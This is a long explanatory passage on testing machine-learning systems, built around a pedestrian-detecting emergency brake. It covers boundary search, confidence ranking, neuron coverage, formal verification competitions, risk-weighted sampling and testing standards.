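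Simple descriptions may also cover fewer failures as models improve. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required, and looked for those skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Most of GPT-4o's errors involved skills that it usually applied correctly, so warnings about those skills would mostly have been false alarms.

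### Which guesses a tester can use

People are best at predicting which tasks a model will fail more often when the tasks differ greatly in length or complexity, especially if they are of the same kind and have checkable answers. A tester of a coding model, for example, has good reason to expect more failures on a two-day project than on a ten-minute repair. People are poor at identifying which of many apparently easy inputs will fail, and the studies of rewording suggest that testers can't safely assume a model that passes on one input will pass on similar ones.

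The pedestrian detector belongs to this harder case. People recognise a pedestrian in a fraction of a second in most pictures, so the time and effort they need hardly separate the risky pictures from the safe ones. Known failures are a better source of test ideas. A tester could reasonably try the hidden objects and misjudged positions in *Humanity's First Exam*, but those failures come from language models, and a detector with a different design and training data may have other weaknesses. Records of what similar detectors have missed would be more relevant. If the detector misses a child in a grey coat, the tester should also change the coat, the van and the light one at a time, because the cause may not be the one a person would notice first.

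## Searching for the inputs at which a model changes its answer

Running a trained detector on a picture takes a fraction of a second, so a search program can run it on thousands of inputs and look for the borders where its answer changes. This can reveal borders that nobody wrote down, but the tester still has to work out whether they are in the right place.

### Halving the gap between two answers

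The simplest search starts with two inputs that get different answers. The three-neuron detector described earlier recognises a certain pedestrian at 10 metres but misses the same pedestrian at 32 metres, so its answer must change somewhere in between. The tester can find the place by repeated halving, as AutoBVA does, each time keeping the half whose ends still have different answers:

| Step | Recognised at (m) | Missed at (m) | Midpoint (m) | Score at midpoint | Answer |
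|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 21 | 0.8 | recognised |
| 2 | 21 | 32 | 26.5 | −0.3 | missed |
| 3 | 21 | 26.5 | 23.75 | 0.25 | recognised |
| 4 | 23.75 | 26.5 | 25.125 | −0.025 | missed |
| 5 | 23.75 | 25.125 | 24.4375 | 0.1125 | recognised |

Five steps reduce the gap from 22 metres to 0.69 metres, and twenty would reduce it to 0.02 millimetres. The border is at 25 metres. But a tester who started at 10 and 50 metres would see correct answers at both and have no change to search for, even though the detector fails in between.

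In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and Bayley (2021) reduce this risk by starting from many random pairs. They tried the method on a program that sorts the points of a rectangle into three colours. In 641 of 1,000 random pairs, the two points had different colours, and after 20 halvings they were less than 0.00001 apart. When plotted, these pairs clearly traced the borders between the colours.

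Zhu and Bayley also trained 48 models to rate red wines, identify poisonous mushrooms or predict which customers would give up a bank's credit card. Features such as a mushroom's colour can't be averaged, so the "midpoint" of two mushrooms takes about half of the differing features from each. They used two other methods as well, which change one input in small steps until the answer changes, then repeatedly halve the gap between the last two inputs. Across all three methods, finding a border pair took an average of about 26 model runs. Nobody had to label any inputs, because the search only compares the model's answers with each other.

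The search can fail on very poor models. Two of the mushroom models classified every mushroom in the training data as poisonous, so random pairs never had different answers. Two of the bank models predicted that every customer would stay, and none of the three methods found a border. These were the least accurate models for their data, so finding no border doesn't mean a model is good.

Combining features can also produce meaningless inputs. Zhu and Bayley give the example of a person who is 2 metres tall and weighs 20 kilograms. They keep such inputs to show how software reacts to bad data. The midpoint between two photographs, however, is nearly always a meaningless blend of two scenes.

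### Searching among realistic inputs

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, avoid blends by changing a description of the input instead of its pixels. The description is a set of curves for a handwritten digit and a series of points along the centre line for a road. A program then draws the digit or simulates a drive along the road.

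Their tool, DeepJanus, starts with inputs that the model handles correctly and makes pairs of slightly different versions by moving points on the curves or the road. It runs the model on both members of each pair. It favours pairs that are close to the border, have similar members, and differ from the pairs it has already saved. It then alters the best pairs and repeats the process, for 4,000 rounds with digits.

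One experiment tested two models that steer a simulated car. The poor model had learned from a single winding road, and the good one from a set that included 30 varied roads. The researchers checked whether the roads that made the car leave its lane met American design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 14.3 metres at the car's speed of about 24 km/h. Of the 229 such roads for the poor model, 56 met the guidelines, compared with only 1 of 142 for the good model. The tightest curve on that one road had a radius 11 centimetres above the minimum.

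This experiment also shows why an input near a border isn't necessarily a fault. Any model that gives more than one answer has borders. If a pedestrian gradually disappears behind a van, the detector has to stop recognising them at some point. Riccio and Tonella therefore count a border as a defect only if there are valid inputs on its failing side.

Validity is harder to judge for handwriting. The researchers showed people 90 digits that a good model had misread and 90 that a poor model had misread, with one person judging each picture. People recognised the intended digit in most of the pictures, 69 from the good model's set and 82 from the poor model's, but they were much less confident about the good model's set.

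The other 21 pictures from the good model illustrate a problem with automatic labelling. DeepJanus made them by changing the shape of clear digits until the model misread them. A tester who assumed that each picture still showed the original digit would have counted these 21 as failures, although a person couldn't recognise that digit either.

The researchers still learned more by changing a digit's description than by changing its pixels. They measured how far each model's border lay from a clear, computer-drawn digit. With DeepJanus, which changes the description, the good model's border was further away, as one would hope. With DLFuzz, which changes pixels directly, the distances for the two models did not differ significantly.

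For the pedestrian detector, a driving simulator could provide the description. A tester could vary the child's position, the coat's colour and the lighting, and the simulator would label each picture, as SMIRK's did. This works if the simulated pictures are close enough to real ones.

### Ranking pictures by the model's confidence

A tester may already have far more real pictures than people can label. According to *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019), ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. The paper's method picks out the pictures the model is most likely to get wrong, so that people can label those first.

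A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. For N classes with probabilities p₁ to p_N, DeepGini calculates the score

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²).

This is the chance that two classes drawn at random according to the probabilities will differ. It is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1. Four pictures from a detector with three classes might have these scores:

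| Picture | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to label | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Last | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.34 |

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They used it to rank 10,000 test pictures and scored the ranking from 0, if all the misread digits came last, to 1, if they all came first. A random order would score about 0.5. DeepGini scored 0.984 and took less than half a second. The network had only 258 neurons, and the largest network in the study had 7,242, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

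### Errors made with high confidence

The formula works badly when a model is confident but wrong. If the detector gives a child in a grey coat a 98% probability of being "neither", the picture's score is about 0.04, and it goes to the end of the queue. Models do make such errors, for example on the deliberately altered digits that Goodfellow and colleagues used.

Even if the probabilities are accurate, many errors can remain at the end of the queue. Suppose a detector is 99% confident about 9,500 pictures and 70% confident about another 500. If its confidence is accurate, it makes 95 errors in the first group and 150 in the second. A tester who labels the 500 uncertain pictures finds all 150. Labelling another 500 finds only about 5 more, because the remaining pictures all have the same confidence and the ranking can't put the errors first.

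If the detector is overconfident and gets 3% of the first group wrong, that group contains 285 errors, nearly twice as many as the uncertain one. The tester can't see this from the ranking, but can discover it by labelling a random sample of the confident pictures. A sample of 300 would contain about 9 errors instead of the expected 3.

Another possible remedy is to look for inputs that differ from the training data, whatever the model's confidence. Researchers call this difference "surprise" and can measure it by comparing the neurons' outputs for a new picture with their outputs for the training pictures. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, rankings based on surprise scored only 0.658. But these rankings favoured pictures that added a new level of surprise to the set rather than the most surprising pictures, so the score is weak evidence against this remedy.

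### Counting the neurons that tests activate

Testers of written code often measure statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests run. If no test runs a statement, the tests can't reveal a mistake in it. This measure is nearly useless for neural networks because almost any picture runs all the code.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes as a variant of statement coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a chosen threshold. In *DeepXplore*, a standard test set of 10,000 digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that even a large test set might leave much of a network untested.

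The three-neuron detector shows how full neuron coverage can miss failures. Its neurons switch on at 20, 30 and 40 metres, so a single test at 50 metres activates all three. The detector answers correctly there and coverage is 100%, but the test does not reveal the failures at shorter distances. Statement coverage has a similar weakness, since a statement that works for one input may fail for another. But a tester can at least read an uncovered statement and work out what input would run it and what should happen then.

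Researchers therefore proposed more detailed measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts how often tests push a neuron's output outside that range. Its designers regarded such outputs as corner cases.

The evidence for these measures is mostly poor. In the digit-reading network studied by Feng and colleagues, a single picture activated every neuron above a threshold of zero. At a threshold of 0.75, it took only 22 pictures to match the coverage of all 10,000, so the measure could hardly help a tester choose among the rest. Rankings based on the coverage measures scored between 0.023 and 0.658, and some were worse than a random order.

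Other studies reached similar conclusions. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that generating tests to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and produced less natural inputs. A 2019 paper reported its result in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults a set of tests revealed.

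Coverage may work better if it focuses on the most important parts of a network. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests that covered more of a network's "critical pathways" failed more often in all the models studied. Researchers were still arguing about coverage in January 2026, when *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviewed a newer measure based on the distribution of neuron outputs within each layer. For now, high neuron coverage is little reason to trust a test set.

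### Proving that no input in a range fails

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a range. A common method calculates limits on each neuron's output and then on the final score. If the limits are too loose to show whether the network meets the requirement, the method splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part.

Suppose a tester wants to prove that the three-neuron detector recognises the pedestrian at every distance from 37 to 40 metres. Its score, as before, is

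1 − 0.2 × max(0, d − 20) + 0.4 × max(0, d − 30) − 0.2 × max(0, d − 40).

Over this range, the first neuron's output lies between 17 and 20, the second's between 7 and 10, and the third's is 0. The score therefore can't be lower than 1 − 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 7 = −0.2. This bound is too low to prove that the score stays above zero, because it combines the first neuron's output at 40 metres with the second's at 37.

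The tester now splits the range at 38.5 metres. In the nearer half, the score is at least 1 − 0.2 × 18.5 + 0.4 × 7 = 0.1. In the farther half, it is at least 1 − 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 0.4. Both limits are above zero, so the detector recognises the pedestrian at every distance in the range, including those nobody tested. If the tester tried to prove the same for 20 to 40 metres, the search would eventually find an input at which the detector fails, called a counterexample.

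The best-known test case for verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that tell pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's state. Researchers wrote ten requirements, four of which are checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. On the first attempt, some tasks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

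A yearly competition now gives each tool 116 seconds per ACAS Xu task. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition. It proved the requirement in 1,982 tasks and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

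The high success rate partly reflects how the organisers and participants choose the tasks. The largest network has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but it accounts for only 18 tasks, so a tool could fail all of them and still solve more than 99% of the total. Some of these tasks allow only one pixel to change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes vision transformers, a modern type of image network, that their designers had shrunk to two or three layers to make verification possible. The competition's object detector receives images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480.

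Results for image classifiers give a better idea of the current limits. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to be easier to verify. It classified 83.5% of a set of tiny test pictures correctly. For 66.0%, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. It reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 6.6%. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, classified only 57.2% of pictures correctly, and the tool proved that the answer would stay correct under such changes for 35.5%.

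Verification tools can also contain faults. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. One of them did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that other programs can check.

Because of rounding, a network's answer very close to a border can also depend on the machine that runs it. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break the requirement on one computer but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore specify which software calculates the official output.

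### Stating what the right answer is

A proof is only as useful as the requirement it proves. Experts can write requirements for ACAS Xu in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but they can't write requirements for images in terms of pixel values. Proofs for most image tasks therefore start from one labelled picture and assume that small changes to its pixels leave the right answer unchanged. This is reasonable for changes too small to see, but if a child in the picture takes one step to the side, many pixels change by far more than the proof allows.

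One set of competition tasks avoids this problem by adding a second network that generates the pictures. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, this generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance ahead of the car. The network under test then estimates the distance from the picture. A tool can try to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over a range of distances and surroundings. Such a range is far more meaningful to a tester than a range of pixel values. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and somebody still has to check that a picture drawn for 20 metres shows a vehicle 20 metres away.

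## Building and judging a test set for a system with a trained part

The complete emergency brake contains exact rules, which boundary tests can check, and a detector that will make some mistakes, which takes large samples to measure. A tester can combine the two in one procedure:

1. State where and when drivers may use the system.
2. Test the coded rules and the input limits at their boundaries.
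3. List the critical situations, starting with those in which a failure would do the most harm.
4. Draw many random cases from each critical situation.
5. Draw a separate random sample from ordinary use.
6. Repeat tests whose results can vary, and change details of the inputs.
7. Revise the classes when a member behaves unexpectedly.

### Limits of use

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. The brake's manufacturer might include all public roads, any time of day and closing speeds up to 40 metres per second, but exclude snow. Without a stated domain, a tester can't decide whether a picture of a snowstorm belongs in the test set.

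Each limit also needs its own tests. If the car has to warn the driver and switch the brake off above 40 metres per second, the tester tries 40.0 and 40.1. If it has to do the same in snow, some part of the car must recognise snow. That part may be another trained model, which would need its own samples.

### The coded parts

The nine boundary tests derived earlier check the braking rule. To run them, the tester can replace the detector with a small program that always answers "pedestrian", so any failure must come from the code. The program can also return scores the tester chooses. If the car should treat a score of 0.50 or more as a pedestrian, the tester tries 0.49 and 0.50. Other tests supply a distance reading of 0, as from a dirty sensor, or a reading that suddenly drops.

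*Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a report from the European standards body ETSI, likewise recommends classical software tests for the code around a model and for the model's integration with the rest of the system.

The tester then has to put the real detector back, because the connection may be faulty too. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the software that prepares data in operation with the software that prepared it for training. For example, the training code might shrink pictures by averaging neighbouring pixels, while the car's code drops every second pixel. Each program would work as intended, but the detector would receive pictures unlike those it learned from.

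### Why a sample of ordinary use is not enough

Suppose 0.1% of approaches to an object are approaches to a pedestrian at night. A random sample of 3,000 approaches contains three of these on average, and has a 5% chance of containing none. If the brake failed in 1% of these approaches, the sample would have only a 3% chance of including any such failure.

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, criticise average scores because an average gives every example the same weight and so depends mainly on common cases. It also counts every failure as equally bad, although mistaking a person for an animal is worse than mistaking a cat for a dog. They add that a typical evaluation of a stop-sign detector ignores whether the picture also contains pedestrians or cyclists.

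A sample size chosen by statistical calculation can still miss rare, critical cases. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe a model that must be 98% accurate, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This takes 601 tests, of which at least 589 must pass. If the tester drew all 601 from ordinary use, there would be a 55% chance that none showed a pedestrian at night. A brake that failed for every such pedestrian could easily meet the target.

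A stricter requirement, suggested for safety-critical systems, is 99% reliability with 95% confidence, which takes 299 tests without a failure. Here too, the result applies only to the kind of situation from which the tester drew the tests.

### Sampling within a critical situation

The tester therefore collects 3,000 approaches to pedestrians at night. To draw them at random, the tester has to decide how often each kind of street, weather, clothing and movement should occur. Recordings from existing cars can provide these frequencies. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also recommend asking experts and using stratified sampling (dividing the population into subgroups and sampling from each).

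Some of these subgroups should be groups of people. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend checking whether failures affect some groups more than others. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of pedestrians at night, the 3,000 approaches include only about 15 of them, so the test set needs a separate, larger sample of wheelchair users.

Most of the 3,000 approaches would probably have to come from recordings or a simulator. A few dozen trials with dummies on a test track can then show whether the simulator is badly wrong. Suppose the brake fails in 1% of the simulated approaches and in 5 of 60 similar ones on the track. If the true rate were 1%, five or more failures would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such sets of trials. If the brake worked in all 60 trials, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

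### Weighting failures by frequency and harm

Suppose the brake fails in 30 of the 3,000 approaches to pedestrians at night. Its estimated failure rate there is 1%, with a 95% confidence range of about 0.7% to 1.4%. In a separate sample of 3,000 other approaches, it fails six times. The next table combines these results, using an invented harm of 1 for an average failure in ordinary use and 1,000 for a failure with a pedestrian at night:

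| | Pedestrians at night | Other approaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Failures in the tests | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.2% | |
| Share of real approaches | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Failures per 100,000 real approaches | 1 | 200 | 201 |
| Harm per failure | 1,000 | 1 | |
| Harm per 100,000 real approaches | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

Dividing 36 failures by 6,000 tests gives 0.6%, which is not the failure rate on any real road, because half the tests took place at night with a pedestrian. ETSI gives a similar warning about tests that spread evenly over combinations of conditions. The share that fail is a poor measure of quality until the tester weights the results by how often each combination occurs. For the brake, the weighted rate is

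0.999 × 0.2% + 0.001 × 1% = 0.2008%.

Pedestrians at night add only 0.001 percentage points to this rate. The estimate for other approaches has a 95% range of about 0.07% to 0.43%, which is too wide for anyone to tell from the overall rate whether the brake works at night. Yet in this example these pedestrians suffer five-sixths of the expected harm.

The overall failure rate can fall while the brake becomes more dangerous. Suppose the developers retrain the detector, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 3% for pedestrians at night but falls from 0.2% to 0.15% in other approaches. Failures per 100,000 approaches fall from 201 to 153, but the harm rises from 1,200 to 3,150.

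These totals depend on how harmful each failure is and how often each situation occurs, which the tests can't measure. If a failure at night were only 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, ordinary failures would do twice as much harm in the original example. If the manufacturer sold the car mainly in cities, where pedestrians at night might be three times as common, the harm to them would triple. The tester should therefore report the separate failure rates as well as the total. The manufacturer can also set a maximum failure rate for each critical situation, so that fewer needless stops on motorways can't make up for more missed pedestrians.

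### Repeating and varying the tests

Running a fixed detector twice on the same picture usually gives the same answer, although Dussa-Zieger and colleagues note that rounding and parallel hardware can cause differences in large networks. Results from the complete brake vary more, because the camera may take its picture a moment earlier or later, so track trials are worth repeating. Tests of language models are also worth repeating, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

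Changing one detail of a test at a time gives information that repeating the same test can't. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between the results for two related inputs. For example, if the brake works for a pedestrian in a red coat, it should also work when the coat is blue. The tester needs no new label for the second picture, but the assumed relation has to be right. It may not hold if the coat is almost black and the street has no lights, because even a person might not see the pedestrian.

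Random samples and deliberate variations complement each other. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a 1986 proposal by Guida and Mauri to test language systems on both a random sample and differently worded sentences with the same meaning.

Variations don't count as independent cases, though. Suppose the tester makes four variations of each of the 3,000 approaches, for 15,000 runs including the originals, and every variation has the same result as its original. The failure rate is still 1%. If the tester treated the runs as independent, the confidence range would shrink to less than half its proper width, even though the variations had added no information about other pedestrians.

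### Splitting a class

The procedure so far assumes that the tester has chosen sensible classes. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, treat each class as a belief that new cases may overturn. Experts first divide the inputs by features such as day or night. A class remains "believed" as long as the model gives the same result for every tested member, such as detecting the vehicle ahead.

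Suppose a detector misses a white lorry in heavy snow, although it has detected every other vehicle in the same class. If the model is wrong, the developers should change it. If they consider the result acceptable, they should split the class, by adding snow as a feature or by separating white vehicles from others. Splitting the class doesn't make the miss less dangerous. If drivers are allowed to use the system in snow, the developers still have to improve the detector or change the limits of use.

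A new feature also creates combinations that nobody has tested. With 50 features that each have two values, covering every pair of values takes at most 4,900 tests. Adding snow as a feature makes this coverage incomplete, but a second snowy picture can complete it if it differs from the first in all 50 other features. Two pictures are clearly too few to show how well a detector works in snow.

Cheng and Yan tried an automatic version on a small network that keeps a car in its lane. The network had six numerical inputs, and the program cut their ranges into smaller intervals whenever two cases in the same class led to different steering decisions. After 1,000 test cases, it had divided one input, the car's sideways speed, into 28 intervals. After 80,000, it had 41 intervals and rarely made new cuts.

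This slowdown is weaker evidence than it seems. The final interval counts for the six inputs multiply to about 11.7 million classes, so the 80,000 test cases can fall into fewer than 1% of them. The method also counts a new case as consistent if no earlier case fell into its class.

The strict rule doesn't suit the pedestrian detector. With a failure rate of 1%, a class of 3,000 approaches contains about 30 exceptions, and splitting it after each one would leave many tiny classes. The tester should look for a feature that many of the failures share. Suppose the brake failed in 24 of the 600 approaches in rain and 6 of the 2,400 in dry weather. The failure rates are then 4% and 0.25%, which is a good reason to treat rainy nights as a separate class.

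The tester should confirm the difference on a new sample, because comparing the failures on 50 irrelevant features will typically produce two or three differences that look statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Looking for missing classes

Splitting a class helps only if the test set already contains some of the difficult cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a way to find missing cases. The tester chooses a measure of the test data, such as how many combinations of weather and light it contains, adds data where the test set falls short, and checks whether the model does worse on the additions. If it does, the additions have exposed a weakness, and the tester repeats the process with other measures.

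In one case study, a model missed 3.33% of stop signs in an existing set of pictures. The set contained no snow, so Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow, and the model then missed 32.6%. In the other, a model had to mark railway tracks and other objects in pictures. The test set covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, but the labels did not include fog. Sahu and Carlan found that artificial fog reduced the overlap between the areas the model marked and the correct ones from 57.68% to 43.87%.

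These experiments show that high coverage means little if the list of conditions is incomplete, but not how often the models would fail in real snow or fog. Artificial snow might hide a sign completely, and then a person would miss it too. In another experiment, Sahu and Carlan altered pictures to produce combinations of neuron activity missing from the test set, and the model missed 98.33% of the stop signs. Without knowing how realistic these pictures were, nobody can say how much of that failure rate would carry over to real roads.

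If a tester keeps only the additions that lower a model's score, the test set exaggerates how often the model fails. The easy questions that Kelly and colleagues kept because some model had missed them have the same problem. Defect-based testing is therefore useful for adding "rain at night" to the list of critical situations, but the tester still needs a random sample of rainy nights to measure the failure rate.

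### From the detector to the whole system

A detector's failure rate differs from the risk from the complete vehicle, which may have several detectors. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) worked out how to get from the failure rate to the vehicle's risk for driverless freight trains. They kept the trained obstacle detector separate from the conventional control software because existing railway standards cover that software.

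For the detector, they analysed the network's internal calculations to divide the possible pictures into classes. Statistical tests based on these classes estimate the probability that an error remains, with an upper limit at a stated confidence level. They put such probabilities into a mathematical model of the train's whole detection system to calculate how often it would fail dangerously.

Peleska and colleagues' design has three detection units, each with two channels. The system accepts a result only if all three units agree, and otherwise switches to a safe state. They calculated that such a system, using cameras alone, could have fewer than 10^−7 dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about 1,100 years of continuous operation. The result applies only up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for faster trains.

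The calculation holds only if the units fail independently. If each of three units independently misses 1% of obstacles, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if one obstacle in 1,000 is hard enough that all three miss it, the combined system fails at least 1,000 times as often. Units trained on similar pictures may well miss the same obstacles. Ariane 5's backup navigation unit failed for the same reason as the active one because both ran identical software.

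A tester can check for shared weaknesses by running the units on the same cases. If two detectors each fail on 30 of 3,000 approaches and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same approach only 0.3 times on average. Ten joint failures would be strong evidence that the detectors share a weakness.

The design also suits trains better than cars. If each of three units independently raises a false alarm on 1% of clear approaches, at least one will do so on about 3% of them. A freight train can usually stop safely, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash.

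### What current guidance recommends

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (TR 29119-11, 2020) introduced testers to the subject. The guidelines describe the lack of a reliable oracle as the main challenge and cover methods such as metamorphic testing and neuron coverage. The evidence for neuron coverage has since proved mostly poor.

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (TS 42119-2, 2025) contains requirements as well as guidance. It tells testers to choose tests according to risk and adds separate stages for testing the data and the model. It hasn't formally replaced the older guidelines, which ISO/IEC still lists as published.

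For cars, the most relevant document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called PAS 8800. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by a model's inadequate outputs as well as by ordinary faults. According to ISO, manufacturers can use the properties it describes to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk, but the document doesn't give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

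Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, apply this approach to data. They analyse the hazards that inadequate data could cause, derive requirements for the dataset and check that it meets them. For the brake, the danger of missing a child at night could lead to a requirement for a minimum number of labelled night pictures that include children.

The April 2026 syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues is for a testers' examination. ISTQB will withdraw the English version of the previous examination in April 2027.

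| Document | Main use for the brake's tester |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 2020 | An introduction to the available methods |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 | Choosing tests for the data, the model and the system by risk |
| ISO, 2024 | Building a safety argument for a car |
| ETSI, 2025 | Interpreting failure rates and weighting test results |
| Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, 2026 | Calculating sample sizes and keeping test data independent |

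The documents largely agree on testing by risk, but a tester still has to decide what counts as good enough. A requirement of 99% reliability would accept a brake that fails for almost one in 100 pedestrians at night. ETSI notes that a single unexpected result doesn't necessarily mean that a machine learning system has failed. That is reasonable for a detector whose requirements allow some errors, but a failure to detect a child still deserves investigation, because the cause may affect many other children.

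### Signs of a bad test set

A test set exaggerates a model's quality if the model has already seen some of the cases in training. ISO/IEC's 2025 document defines test data as separate from training data, but checking for identical files isn't enough to ensure that separation. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are different files that show almost the same scene. Suppose half of the 3,000 approaches at night come from drives that also supplied training pictures, and the brake handles all of those correctly. A true failure rate of 1% on new approaches would then be measured as 0.5%. The developers should assign each drive entirely to training or to testing, and preferably keep the places and people separate too.

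Another warning sign is a long list of critical situations with only one example of each. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that a single picture can satisfy their coverage measure for a critical situation. A brake that fails for 10% of children who run out from behind vans has a 90% chance of passing a test with one such child. At 95% confidence, that pass rules out only failure rates above 95%.

A reader should also distrust a failure rate if nobody can say how the testers chose the cases. "The brake passed 99.4% of 6,000 tests" would be true of the earlier example, but it would hide the 1% failure rate at night and overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend documenting both the results and how the testers built the set.

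Finally, a test set loses its value as independent evidence when developers use it to improve the model. Suppose they train 20 versions of the detector, each of which makes the brake fail for 1% of pedestrians at night. If the versions fail on different pictures, the one with the best score will have only about 20 failures in 3,000 tests. The developers might pick it and report a failure rate of 0.7%, although its true rate is 1%, the same as the others.

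Dussa-Zieger and colleagues therefore recommend comparing versions of the model on one set of data and evaluating the final version once on another. If the final version fails on some cases and the developers retrain it, they should keep those cases to check that the same mistakes don't return. They need to draw new cases to estimate the retrained model's failure rate.
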